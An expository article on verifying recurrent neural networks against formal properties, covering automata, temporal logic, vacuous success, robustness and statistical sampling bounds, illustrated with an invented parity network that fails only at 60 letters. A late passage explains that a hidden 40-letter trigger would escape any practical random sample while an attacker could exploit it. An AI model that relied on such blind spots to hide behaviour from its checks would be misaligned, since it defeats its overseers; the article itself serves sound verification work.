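# Verifying properties of recurrent neural networks as evidence of intended behaviour

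## What is checked: recurrent networks, properties and verdicts

A recurrent neural network processes sequences, such as text, sensor readings or daily weather records for a river basin. It reads one element at a time and after each one updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which is its only record of the sequence so far. Its output depends on this vector. Because the network can repeat the same update any number of times, it accepts sequences of any length, and a finite set of tests can cover only a small fraction of them. Property verification is a family of methods for checking behaviour beyond those tests. Someone writes part of the intended behaviour, meaning what the people responsible want the system to do, as a precise statement called a property (or specification). An algorithm then searches for a sequence that violates the property, bounds the probability of a violation,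 or proves that no violation exists within stated limits.

Engineers have checked hardware designs and some software in this way for decades. A neural network's instructions come from training rather than from a programmer. As Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, the network still follows them exactly, so in principle it can be checked in the same way.

### Recurrent networks

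Three things define a recurrent network: an initial state h₀, an update function and an output function. In the simplest design, the Elman network, step t computes

hₜ = f(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ + b)

yₜ = g(V·hₜ + d)

where xₜ is the input at that step, hₜ the new hidden state and yₜ the output. The matrices W, U and V and the vectors b and d hold the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The functions f and g are simple nonlinear ones. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

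Two refinements are widespread, the long short-term memory (LSTM) cell and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). An LSTM cell adds a second vector, the cell state, and learned gates that set how much of it to erase, overwrite and output at each step, so information can survive for long periods. A GRU also uses gates but has fewer weights and no separate cell state. For verification, the cell state counts as part of the hidden state because the next step depends on both.

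Such networks are in daily use in 2026. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that produces Google's flood forecasts. Its two stacked LSTM layers process a 365-day sequence of weather data and predict river flow up to seven days ahead. The system runs behind Google's public FloodHub site, and Google has released the code. *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen) reports that the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute found the system's forecasts comparable in quality to those of traditional, locally calibrated models.

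Recurrence has also returned to language models, in altered form. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) groups classical recurrent networks with linear attention and state space models, all of which compress earlier input into a state that they update. Production models commonly mix such layers with attention layers, and *M$^2$RNN* (2026) gives the ratio as seven recurrent layers to one attention layer. The motivating example in Steifer's *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) is Qwen3-Next, a 48-layer language model that alternates runs of recurrent blocks with attention blocks. An attention layer reads earlier inputs directly, so a hybrid's memory grows with the sequence, and the definition above fits only its recurrent layers.

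### Languages, automata and properties

The cleanest setting for verification is a network that gives a yes-or-no output for each string of symbols. The symbols are called letters, and they come from a finite set called the alphabet. A word is a finite sequence of letters, including the empty word, which has none. To run the network on a word, the user encodes each letter as a vector and compares the final output with a threshold, often ½. The network accepts the word if the output reaches the threshold. A spam filter works like this, with English words as its "letters" and a whole email as one "word".

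The language of a network R, written L(R), is the set of words it accepts. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) base their method in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* on this view, treating the network as a function from words to 0 or 1 without considering its weights.

A property must also be stated precisely, often as a deterministic finite automaton (here simply an automaton). An automaton has finitely many states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for every state and letter. It accepts a word if the word leads from the start state to an accepting state. Bollig observes that a recurrent network has the same general form, except that it has infinitely many states, which are vectors of real numbers.

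With A for the property automaton, the claim to check is the inclusion

L(R) ⊆ L(A)

or in words: the network accepts nothing that the property forbids. Equality, L(R) = L(A), would be a stronger claim, but it requires an automaton that describes everything the network ought to accept. It could also hold only if some finite automaton matched the network exactly, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues expect to be rare in practice. Inclusion lets A state one requirement and stay silent on the others. It catches only wrong acceptances. To catch wrong rejections one checks the reverse inclusion, L(A) ⊆ L(R), and the same algorithms can do this after swapping the network's answers and the automaton's.

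A property has the same logic when the inputs are measurements instead of letters, as in flood forecasting, but it usually gives a range for each input and an inequality that the output must satisfy.

### A running example

Later sections return to the following invented network. Its alphabet has two letters, a and b, and its builders want it to accept exactly the words with an even number of a's. It classifies every word of up to 59 letters correctly, but it accepts every word of 60 letters or more.

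Three numbers of hidden state are enough to build it by hand. Let the input x be 1 for the letter a and 0 for b, and let the state (u, v, n) start at (0, 0, 0). Each letter triggers the update

u′ = ReLU(u + v − x), v′ = ReLU(x − u − v), n′ = ReLU(n + 1)

The sum u + v equals 1 after an odd number of a's and 0 after an even number, and n is the number of letters read. The network accepts when n − 60(u + v) ≥ 0. After an even number of a's, the left side is n, which is never negative, so the network always accepts. After an odd number, it is n − 60, so the network accepts only if it has read at least 60 letters.

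The property automaton A has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", which is also its only accepting state. The letter a switches the state and b leaves it unchanged. The inclusion L(R) ⊆ L(A) is false, and the shortest words that violate it have 60 letters, such as one a followed by 59 b's. The reverse inclusion is true because this network never rejects a word with an even number of a's, so checking only for wrong rejections would find no fault at any word length.

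Real networks learn this task, known as parity. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) reports 100 per cent in-distribution accuracy for a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, both trained on sequences of 1 to 40 letters.

### Why test accuracy leaves the question open

Changing one output weight of the invented network, the one on n, from 1 to 0 makes the acceptance rule −60(u + v) ≥ 0, which is correct at every length. The faulty and repaired networks give the same answer on all 2⁶⁰ − 1 words of up to 59 letters, roughly 1.15 × 10¹⁸ of them. A tester who ran a million words a second would need about 36,500 years to try them all, and still couldn't tell which network was being tested. At 60 letters, half of all words expose the fault, so a handful of samples would be enough if the tester thought to try that length. But a tester who stopped at 60 would miss a fault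 that appeared only at 6,000 letters or only on one rare pattern of letters.

Some trained networks also work correctly well beyond their training lengths and then fail on longer sequences. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained 27 plain recurrent networks, each on one formula describing the correct behaviour of a lift, an arbiter or a traffic-light controller. The formulas concern infinite sequences, which the researchers encoded as a finite beginning plus a part that repeats forever. Mean accuracy was 100 per cent on the training lengths, which ran from 2 to 64. In tests up to length 512, 25 of the networks kept an accuracy of at least 98 per cent. The other two stayed perfect well past the training lengths and then dropped to 50 per cent, which is chance level. Their accuracy began to fall at lengths 300 and 345, so tests that stopped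 at length 299 would have missed both failures.

Each formula had only one training run, so 2 in 27 is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens, and overall the results are encouraging about generalisation. However, accuracy on long sequences was unstable during the training of both failing networks, a warning sign that would not have been visible in a test score. Pert and colleagues suspect that the trouble arises when the network must remember a single fact for the rest of the sequence, but they leave that hypothesis open.

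Apart from the effect of length, accuracy can mislead because an average over many words says little about any one requirement. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTM networks to imitate random automata, kept those with more than 95 per cent accuracy on their training words, and checked them against 138 properties. Random sampling found violations of 122 of them. This number is less surprising than it looks, because a 95 per cent threshold leaves plenty of room for error.

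### What a check can return

No algorithm can decide, for every network R and every automaton A, whether L(R) ⊆ L(A). Bollig's notes prove that for networks with a ReLU hidden layer and a sigmoid output, it is undecidable whether the network accepts any word at all. This is the special case in which A accepts nothing. The proof shows that these networks can simulate probabilistic finite automata, for which the same question was already known to be undecidable.

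The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A real computer stores the hidden state in finite precision, so a deployed network has finitely many states and an exhaustive search would in theory finish. But a hidden state of 256 numbers at 32 bits each has 2⁸¹⁹² possible bit patterns, which is too many to search. Usable methods therefore give less than a full answer, and they return one of three verdicts.

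A confirmed counterexample is a word that the property forbids and that the network itself accepts. It shows that the property is false, and anyone with a copy of the network can check this by running the word again, without trusting the tool that found it. Confirmation matters because some methods analyse a surrogate automaton, a simpler machine learned from the network, instead of the network itself. A word that violates the property in the surrogate may be one that the network correctly rejects, which makes the counterexample spurious. Even a confirmed counterexample does not show how many others there are or how often users will run into them.

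When a sampling method finds no violation, it reports a bound on the probability of failure. The bound depends on a distribution and two numbers, ε and δ. The distribution determines how the method draws its words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues, for example, by default pick every letter with equal probability and stop after each letter with a fixed chance. ε is the largest failure probability that the claim allows under that distribution, and δ is the chance that the procedure passes a network whose failure probability exceeds ε (their paper writes γ for δ). The verdict is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the words that the network accepts and the property forbids have a total probability below ε. This is not a claim about any particular word. If the distribution rarely produces words of 60 letters, the invented network can legitimately pass with all its faults.

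A proof shows that a property holds for every sequence in a stated set of inputs, up to a stated number of steps called the horizon. Within those limits the guarantee is absolute rather than probabilistic, provided the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a violated property as proved. The method derives the result from the network's weights, typically by computing a region that contains every hidden state the network could reach. For the invented network, a proof with a horizon of 59 steps would be correct even though the first violation comes at step 60. Some methods remove the horizon by finding an invariant, a condition on the hidden state that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

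A run can also end without a verdict, because time ran out or the computed region was too coarse to decide the property. In either case, the property may or may not hold.

### Testing and auditing

Testing means running the network on chosen or sampled inputs and comparing the outputs with what is wanted. It needs no written property, only someone or something that can judge each output, and its result applies only to the inputs tested. A probability bound may use the same runs, but it also needs a declared distribution and a number of samples calculated from ε and δ, which together justify a claim about untested words.

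Auditing is the investigation of a system for problems that nobody may have stated in advance. An auditor may read the training data, follow up odd outputs or look inside the network. In the invented case, an auditor who watched the hidden state would see one coordinate rise by 1 with every letter, and might well ask why a network that tracks odd and even would need to count letters. Checking the network against the parity automaton would not raise that question, though it might turn up the 60-letter word that answers it. An auditor can also ask whether an even number of a's was the right property to require. Engineers call that question validation, and none of the three verdicts helps answer it, because each takes the property as given.

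## Write the intended behaviour as a property

A requirement usually starts as a sentence in ordinary language, such as "never accept a document with an unclosed tag". In engineering, according to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), people collect such sentences throughout the design process, and someone trained in formal methods then translates them into logic by hand. For a network that accepts or rejects words, the translator has to decide which words the sentence covers and whether the network must accept or reject them.

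### Words to reject and words to accept

A negative property specifies words that the network must reject. Let N be an automaton that accepts exactly those words. Swapping N's accepting and non-accepting states gives an automaton A that accepts all other words, so the requirement is again L(R) ⊆ L(A). In the parity example, N would accept the words with an odd number of a's. A counterexample to a negative property is a false positive.

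A positive property specifies words that the network R must accept. If P is the automaton that accepts exactly these words, the claim is the reverse inclusion, L(P) ⊆ L(R), and a counterexample is a false negative. P can be as simple as an automaton for a finite list of words. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) suggest using the network's training documents as this list in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

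Full equivalence, L(R) = L(A), combines both requirements. It suits parity, but for most tasks the intended language is not regular, meaning that no finite automaton accepts exactly its words. A is then what Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a "regular abstraction" of the intended concept. It accepts every word that people could tolerate the network accepting, and the network must never accept any other word.

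### Temporal logic on finite words

Few people want to draw an automaton for every requirement. They can write a regular expression or a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) instead, and standard software compiles either one into an automaton. LTL adds a few operators about order to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, use a version for finite words, in which a formula is true or false at each position:

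- A letter is true at the positions where it stands.
- X φ ("next") is true if a next position exists and φ is true there.
- F φ ("finally") is true if φ is true now or at some later position.
- G φ ("globally") is true if φ is true now and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or later and φ is true at every position before that.

A word satisfies the formula if the formula is true at its first letter.

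The formula G(a → X b), over the letters a, b and c, requires a b directly after every a. Its compiled automaton needs three states. It starts in "no b required", the only accepting state, and stays there on b and c. The letter a moves it to "b required". From there, b moves it back to the start state, while a or c moves it to "violated", where it stays. A word that ends in a finishes in a non-accepting state, so the automaton rejects it. This matches the rule for X, which makes X b false at the last position.

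Khmelnitsky and colleagues recommend LTL because everyday phrases such as "always" and "at some point in the future" have direct counterparts in it. But LTL can't express every regular property. For example, the regular expression b\*(ab\*ab\*)\* describes the strings with an even number of a's, but no LTL formula does, because LTL's operators can't count modulo two.

### The XML example

XML documents mark their structure with pairs of opening and closing tags, which must nest properly. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use XML documents to illustrate a property that covers only part of a task.

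Correct nesting isn't regular. If we run any automaton with n states on 1, 2, and so on up to n + 1 opening tags, two of these inputs, with i and j tags, must end in the same state. If we then append i closing tags to both, the automaton gives the same answer for both documents, although only one is balanced.

A weaker requirement, that every opening tag has its closing tag somewhere after it, is regular. In LTL this is G(`<t>` → F `</t>`) for each tag name t. The automaton only has to track which names still need a closing tag, so k names require 2ᵏ states, or four for "book" and "author". The first three documents below come from the two versions of the article by Khmelnitsky and colleagues.

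| Document | Correctly nested | Every opening tag closed later |
|---|---|---|
| `<book><author></author></book>` | yes | yes |
| `<book><author></author><author></book>` | no | no |
| `<book><author><author></author></book>` | no | yes |
| `<book><author></book></author>` | no | yes |

In the third document, two opening tags share one closing tag, and in the fourth, the tag pairs overlap. Neither document is well-formed XML, but a network that accepted both would still satisfy the property.

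### Vacuous success and bracketing

A network that rejects every word satisfies every negative property, because its language is empty and the empty set is a subset of L(A) for any A. The verdict is correct even though the network is useless. Similarly, a network that accepts every word satisfies every positive property. A user cannot detect either case from a tool's report of "property satisfied".

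The remedy is to bracket the network between a positive and a negative property:

L(P) ⊆ L(R) ⊆ L(A)

If P contains at least one word and A excludes at least one, no constant network can pass. The inclusion L(P) ⊆ L(A) is worth confirming before checking any network, and confirming it requires only the two automata. If it fails, no network can meet both requirements.

The more words lie between a bracket's two ends, the fewer of the network's answers it fixes. For example, in documents with a single tag name and no text, each letter is an opening or a closing tag, so there are 1,024 words of length 10. Let A be the closing-tag property, which here permits exactly the 512 words that end in a closing tag. Let P be the regular set of correctly nested words with at most three levels of nesting, which has 34 words of this length. The bracket then fixes the network's answer on 546 words, the 34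 in P and the 512 outside A, and leaves 478 open. The network ought to accept the 8 of these that are correctly nested but deeper than three levels and reject the other 470, but it could get all 478 wrong and still pass both checks.

Better properties shrink the gap between the required and permitted sets. Also requiring the word to begin with an opening tag halves the permitted set to 256 words, 222 of which are not required. Raising the nesting limit in P from three to four adds 7 words to the required set. But no pair of automata can close the gap at every length, because correct nesting would then be a regular language.

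A single property can also be vacuous. For example, G(a → X b) is true of every word without an a. If someone mistakenly sets the lower limit of a numerical input range above the upper limit, there are no inputs to check, so every network satisfies the property. Asking the tool for one input within the stated ranges exposes this mistake.

### Robustness

Many people who verify networks don't specify which answers are right and check only for robustness, which means that small changes to the input don't change the answer. For words, Khmelnitsky and colleagues start with a set L of words that the network accepts and choose a distance r. The neighbourhood Bᵣ(L) contains every word within distance r of some word in L. Exact robustness is the positive property Bᵣ(L) ⊆ L(R). Their probabilistic version requires the words in Bᵣ(L) that the network rejects to have a total probability below ε.

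The distance is usually Hamming or Levenshtein distance. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two words of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one word into the other. If L is regular, so is its neighbourhood under either distance, and an automaton can represent that neighbourhood even when it has too many words to list. For example, a 50-letter word over a five-letter alphabet has about 2.2 billion words within Hamming distance 5.

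Choosing a distance means assuming that small edits under that distance never change the right answer. This is always false for parity, because changing one a to b switches the number of a's between even and odd, so a correct parity network is as fragile as possible. Khmelnitsky and colleagues chose their distances to fit their languages. For a network meant to accept exactly the words of even length, they used Hamming distance, since substitutions preserve length. The correct network would have failed under Levenshtein distance, which also allows insertions, because a single insertion makes an even length odd. For networks that model a communication protocol and an e-commerce site, they added a dummy letter that doesn't affect the right answer and counted only insertions of that letter.

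When the inputs are numbers, robustness around a given input x̂ is the statement

for all x: if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ r, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ s

where r limits the change in the input and s the change in the output. This follows the formula that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give for networks in general. For a classifier, one can require instead that the winning class stay the same, as Bollig does.

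With a recurrent network, x is a whole sequence of vectors, and the choice of norm affects which changes the property covers. Bollig measures the change by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. If a rain gauge reads 1 mm too high on each of 365 days, the Manhattan distance is 365 mm. A limit of 10 mm on the total would exclude this ordinary fault, but a limit of 1 mm on each day would include it. Proving either version requires bounds on the hidden state, which a later section covers.

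A classifier f that gives the same output for every input is perfectly robust, because f(x) − f(x̂) is always zero and the property holds for every r. Bollig's fairness property requires that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender or ethnicity, get the same decision. It has the same weakness, because a bank that refuses every loan satisfies it. Robustness is therefore little evidence of intended behaviour until someone specifies which answers are right. One way to do this is to require robustness around labelled examples of both classes. In one set of experiments, Khmelnitsky and colleagues drew 100 positive and 100 negative words for each language, and no constant network could pass on both sets. This is another bracket, where P is the union of the neighbourhoods of known positives and A is everything outside the neighbourhoods of known negatives.

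Such a bracket is narrow because it doesn't cover inputs far from the examples. Ideally, a property would cover all the inputs the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the training inputs.

Properties that refer to what the inputs mean come closer to expressing the intended behaviour. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the oldest benchmark in network verification, a feed-forward network that advises pilots on collision avoidance. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. A network that always gave this advice would violate the property. The cruise-control and contact-tracing requirements in a later section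 are also domain-specific properties of this kind.

### If no specification exists

People train networks mostly for tasks that they can't specify. In *Formal verification of neural networks?*, Leucker (2020) argues that machine learning is popular because it can be used for such tasks, so traditional verification is the wrong tool. Bollig gives the standard example that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that with such a definition people would probably not need a network.

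Khmelnitsky and colleagues, with Leucker among them, reply that the formula can be a query about one aspect of the system instead of a specification of it. The model checker then becomes a general tool for answering such queries. A hydrologist can't write tomorrow's river flow as a formula of the past year's weather, but can insist that the forecast never be negative. Leucker himself still holds that people must formalise their informal requirements if they want formal evidence that they have built the right system.

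The reply succeeds, but once a property is only a query, a list of satisfied properties has no natural end, and nobody can say what fraction of the intended behaviour it covers. The training set can serve as an approximate specification, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues also mention, but checking a network against its training set is ordinary testing.

### Finding properties nobody wrote down

One can also work in the opposite direction: describe in logic what the network does, and let people judge whether they want it. LEXR, the tool that Ghosh and Neider built, produces such descriptions in LTL. The user supplies a query ψ, itself an LTL formula, which selects a region of words. LEXR looks for a formula φ that describes the network's behaviour there:

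L(φ) = L(R) ∩ L(ψ)

Suppose a network accepts the non-empty words that consist only of a's or only of b's. The query F a is about words with at least one a, and the right answer is G a.

LEXR alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner keeps a list of words with the network's classification of each and proposes the smallest formula that fits them all. It finds this formula by using a satisfiability solver to check whether any formula of size at most n fits the list, and searching over n. In round i, the verifier draws (i·ln 2 − ln δ)/ε random words, rounded up, and compares the formula's classifications with the network's. If they disagree on a word, the verifier returns it to the learner. If they agree on every word, LEXR stops, and with confidence 1 − δ the formula disagrees with the network only on words of total probability below ε. Each round is another chance to stop wrongly,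 so the samples grow to keep that risk at most δ/2ⁱ in round i and below δ in total. Ghosh and Neider set both ε and δ to 0.05, which gives 74 words in round 1 and 199 in round 10.

The experiments covered six LSTM networks, with each LEXR query run 250 times for up to 400 seconds per run. Two of the networks had faults that didn't show up in their test scores. One scored 100 per cent on its test set for G(a → X b), which requires every a to be followed immediately by a b. LEXR returned a different formula, and the verifier found a 34-letter word that the network accepted even though its sixth letter, an a, is followed by a c. The other network recognised email addresses with 99.97 per cent accuracy on about 3,800 random test words. Valid addresses in this task can't start with a digit, so LEXR should have answered the query "starts with a digit" with "false", meaning that the network accepts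 no such word. Instead it returned a formula that requires a dot five places after the first character, because the verifier had found several accepted words that began with digits. The network also accepted some addresses with two @ signs.

The accepted words are more reliable evidence than the formula, which may be wrong on 5 per cent of words and so can differ from the expected one even if the network is perfect. The guarantee is also weak for rare behaviour, because if the accepted words in a region have a total probability below 0.05, the answer "false" satisfies it even though the network accepts some words there.

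LEXR did worst on the network with the hardest task, recognising balanced parentheses. Its formulas were 100 per cent accurate for nine of twelve queries, but for the other three it always ran out of time and its formulas averaged 54 per cent. One of the three was G(l → F r), where l and r are left and right parentheses. This is the closing-tag property from the XML example. Inside the region this formula defines, the network has to count, and no LTL formula describes balanced parentheses exactly. Mayr and Yovine's method, which learns an automaton from the network, was more accurate on three of the twelve queries, but its automata averaged at least 44 states, while LEXR's largest formula had size 8. LEXR also relies on the user to choose the regions. Someone had to think of asking about leading digits, though they did not have to anticipate the odd rule about the dot.

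### Checking the property itself

A formula can differ slightly from the sentence it is meant to express. One of the parentheses queries is F(l ∧ X(G ¬r)), which Ghosh and Neider describe as a left parenthesis with no right parenthesis from the next position onwards. The word rl seems to fit this description, since nothing follows its left parenthesis, but it doesn't satisfy the formula, because their rule for X makes X false at the last position. If a network made the obvious error of accepting rl, this query would not reveal it.

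People are not good at spotting such differences. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether specifications would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a grid game of capture-the-flag. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measurements over time. Participants' mean accuracy was 45 per cent (standard deviation 20 points). They also leaned towards approval, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. For verification, this bias is worse than a lean towards rejection, because a proof of a wrong property looks just like a proof of the right one. The result also casts some doubt on LEXR's premise that small formulas are easy to understand, although Ghosh and Neider's formulas are mostly short and a set of constraints on a game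 is harder to judge.

Language models can do some of the translation, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warns that they make errors and need careful human supervision. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, tested whether having a model ask questions first helps. Their 189 tasks called for specifications of ordinary program functions in Lean, a language with machine-checked proofs. One model could ask a simulated developer up to three or up to ten questions and then wrote a clearer description, which a second model turned into Lean. The best combination got 124 tasks right, 12 more than without questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, it solved fewer tasks with questions than without. Most of the losses were in the postcondition, which states what the output must be. The simulated developer could see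 the reference solution, so these figures don't show how well the method would work with people, who often haven't decided what they want in unusual cases.

For systems with learned components, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that models generate candidate requirements, and that consistency checks, test evidence and human review gradually establish which ones are valid. This is a research agenda without results so far, but parts of it already take little computation for automata. A program can check whether any word satisfies the property. If none does, only a network that rejects everything can pass. The program can also generate short words on either side of the property's boundary, so that a domain expert can judge examples instead of reading the formula. Words from the gap between P and A are especially useful, because the expert's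 answers show where to tighten the bracket.

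## Sample sequences and bound the failure rate

Once a property is expressed as an automaton A, the simplest way to check a network against it is statistical model checking, which runs both on random words until it finds one that the network accepts and A rejects.

### The procedure

The user declares a distribution over words, picks ε and δ, and computes a sample size n from them. A program then repeats three steps up to n times:

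1. Draw a word at random, independently of all earlier words.
2. Run the network and the automaton on it.
3. If the network accepts the word and the automaton rejects it, stop and report a counterexample.

If the program finds no counterexample among the n words, it reports that the property is satisfied, which means only that the failure probability is below ε with confidence 1 − δ. Any counterexample it finds is genuine, because the network itself accepted that word.

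Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw words letter by letter, as described earlier. If the sampler stops with probability p before each letter, a word of k letters comes up with probability

Pr(a₁a₂…aₖ) = π(a₁)·π(a₂)·…·π(aₖ)·(1 − p)ᵏ·p

where π(a) is the probability of the letter a. The mean length is 1/p − 1 and the variance is (1 − p)/p². With p = 0.2, words have 4 letters on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and a fifth of all draws are the empty word. Every word has some chance of appearing, but the chance falls exponentially with its length.

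This check requires only the ability to send inputs to the network and read its answers, not access to its weights. Mayr, Visca and Yovine work under the same restriction in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, although their method also involves learning.

### How many words to draw

Let q be the true failure probability: the total probability, under the declared distribution, of the words that the network accepts and A rejects. One sample size comes from asking how likely a bad network is to survive. If q ≥ ε, a single random word misses all the failures with probability at most 1 − ε. All n independent words miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). To keep this at or below δ, it is enough to take

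n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3, so n samples without a violation support an ε of roughly 3/n. For example, 3,000 words without a violation support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000.

The other sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true one. If m of the n words are failures, the inequality is

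Pr(|m/n − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

This is the form in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies it to recurrent controllers, with sampled hidden states. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.0005, the first formula requires 15,202 words and the second 16,588,100, about 1,100 times as many. With the larger sample, one can estimate q to within ε, however many words fail. This is useful to people who can tolerate some failures and want to know the rate. For example, if 530 of 26,492 words fail, they can say with 99 per cent confidence that q lies between 1 and 3 per cent. But a procedure that stops at the first violation passes a network only when m = 0, so it needs only the first formula.

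Neither formula contains the size of the network or the number of possible words, so a robustness check on a word with 2.2 billion neighbours needs no more samples than one on a word with a few thousand.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues nevertheless used the Hoeffding count for plain sampling, with ε and δ both at 0.0005 and a time limit of ten minutes. Their sampler ran the network 286,063 times in 92 seconds on average, or about 3,100 times a second. At that speed, the smaller count would take about five seconds, but the 16.6 million runs that the Hoeffding count requires would take an hour and a half. Most of the 16 checks that found no violation therefore probably reached the time limit without completing the guarantee.

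The Hoeffding formula for the number of samples is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), but the 2020 version of the article by Khmelnitsky and colleagues exchanges ε and δ, printing ln(2/ε)/(2δ²) in both the algorithm and the proof. The 2022 journal version corrects the algorithm but not the proof. Their experiments are unaffected because they set ε and δ to the same value. For a user who wants ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, however, the exchanged formula gives 1,521 words, while the correct one gives about 1.84 million. Even the smaller sample that is enough when no failures are found is 2,996 words. A network that fails on exactly 1 word in 1,000 would pass 1,521 draws without a failure about 22 per cent of the time, more than four times the 5 per cent risk that the user accepted.

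δ describes the testing procedure, not any one network that passes. If a team submits 2,000 networks that all fail more often than ε, a test with δ = 0.0005 will wrongly pass at most one of them on average. Repetition adds to the risk, so a team that tests, retrains and tests again at δ = 0.05 has up to a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one of twenty bad versions.

The automaton-learning algorithms of Khmelnitsky and colleagues have to repeat such a check many times. They keep the total risk below δ by enlarging the sample at every check, using the same formula as LEXR. The increase is small. At ε = δ = 0.0005, the tenth check takes 29,065 words. A team that retrains its network could use the same formula, provided it draws new words each time, because words the network has trained on are no longer a random sample of its behaviour.

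### The running example

The invented parity network is wrong only on words with at least 60 letters and an odd number of a's. Suppose a user checks it with p = 0.2 and equal letter probabilities. The sampler reaches 60 letters with probability 0.8⁶⁰, about 1.5 in a million, and the network fails on half of the words that long, so q is about 0.77 in a million.

A run of 15,202 words has about a 1.2 per cent chance of containing a failure, so the network nearly always passes. In 16.6 million words, the expected number of failures is 12.7, and the chance of finding none is about 3 in a million. The longer run would typically stop long before the end, after 1.3 million words on average, with a counterexample of about 64 letters.

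A pass would be correct after either run, because it claims that q is below 0.0005 and the true value is about 650 times smaller. The counterexample is also correct, because the inclusion L(R) ⊆ L(A) is false. Two people who check the same network against the same property, with the same distribution, ε and δ, will almost always reach opposite verdicts if they use different formulas, even though neither has made a mistake. The procedure limits the chance that a bad network passes, but a network with q below ε can still fail.

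### What the choice of distribution decides

The user could also have changed p. All four rows below concern the same faulty network and a sample of 15,202 words.

| Stopping probability p | Mean word length | Failure probability q | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.00000077 | 1.2% |
| 0.15 | 5.7 | 0.000029 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.0009 | over 99.99% |
| 1/61 | 60 | 0.19 | over 99.99% |

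The network's pass is correct in the first two rows, where q is below ε = 0.0005, but not in the other two. The correct result changes at a mean length of about 8 letters, and neither the network nor the property determines whether the user should choose a mean above or below that.

A bound for one distribution carries over to another only if the two are close. If no word is more than c times as likely in deployment as under the sampler, the failure probability in deployment is below c·ε. This follows from adding up the probabilities of the failing words. Suppose a customer sends the parity network only 60-letter words, with the letters still random. Each of these words is about 3.3 million times as likely in deployment as under the sampler with p = 0.2, so c·ε is about 1,600. This bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, and the network gets half of the customer's words wrong.

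Structured inputs raise a similar difficulty at any length. If a sampler builds XML documents by drawing 20 tags at random, using two tag names and no text, only about 16 in a million are correctly nested. A network that rejected every valid document would then satisfy the claim "the network wrongly rejects valid documents with probability below 0.0005", because valid documents are rarer than that in the sample. The remedy is to sample only valid documents, so that ε refers to a share of them. This is practical when the valid documents form a regular language. In some of their robustness experiments, Khmelnitsky and colleagues used an algorithm by Bernardi and Giménez that draws a uniformly random word of a chosen length from any regular language. Documents correctly nested up to a fixed depth form such a language.

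Longer words exposed the parity network's fault, but they would be little help in finding a rare trigger. Suppose the network instead accepted every word that contained one particular run of 40 letters. Even with a mean length of 60, fewer than 3 random words in 100 billion would contain it. No sample of practical size would find the trigger, but an attacker who knew it could use it every time.

In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso hypothesize that correctness properties of neural networks must be probabilistic to capture correctness in practice. This is reasonable when the inputs come from a process that does not respond to the network, such as rainfall over a river basin, as long as the sampler reproduces that process well. It is much less reasonable for a spam filter, because spammers look for messages that get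 through and can send one a million times once they find it. Their second hypothesis, that checking such properties will take a combination of sampling and symbolic techniques, is more convincing, since symbolic methods can analyze input sequences that a sampler would never draw.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues list the distribution among the drawbacks of plain sampling. They say it should somehow take both the network and the property automaton into account, and they tried two ways of using such information in their own search method, which a later section describes. The search found violations in 94 of the 138 checks with ordinary random words, and in 109 with words drawn from an automaton learned from the network. The third sampler explored the tree of all words and preferred those on which the network's output was close to the threshold of ½, because such words can lead to others that the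 network accepts. It found violations in only 30 checks, which the researchers attribute to the scoring function.

These samplers look for violations, and finding none is weaker evidence than the formulas suggest. Both sample sizes assume independent draws from one declared distribution. Words drawn from a learned automaton follow a different distribution from words generated letter by letter, so any bound would apply to the automaton's distribution. The tree exploration chooses each word based on earlier ones, so it gives no bound when it finds no violations. A user who wants both violations and a bound can search first with whichever method finds the most violations, then draw a fresh independent sample for the bound.

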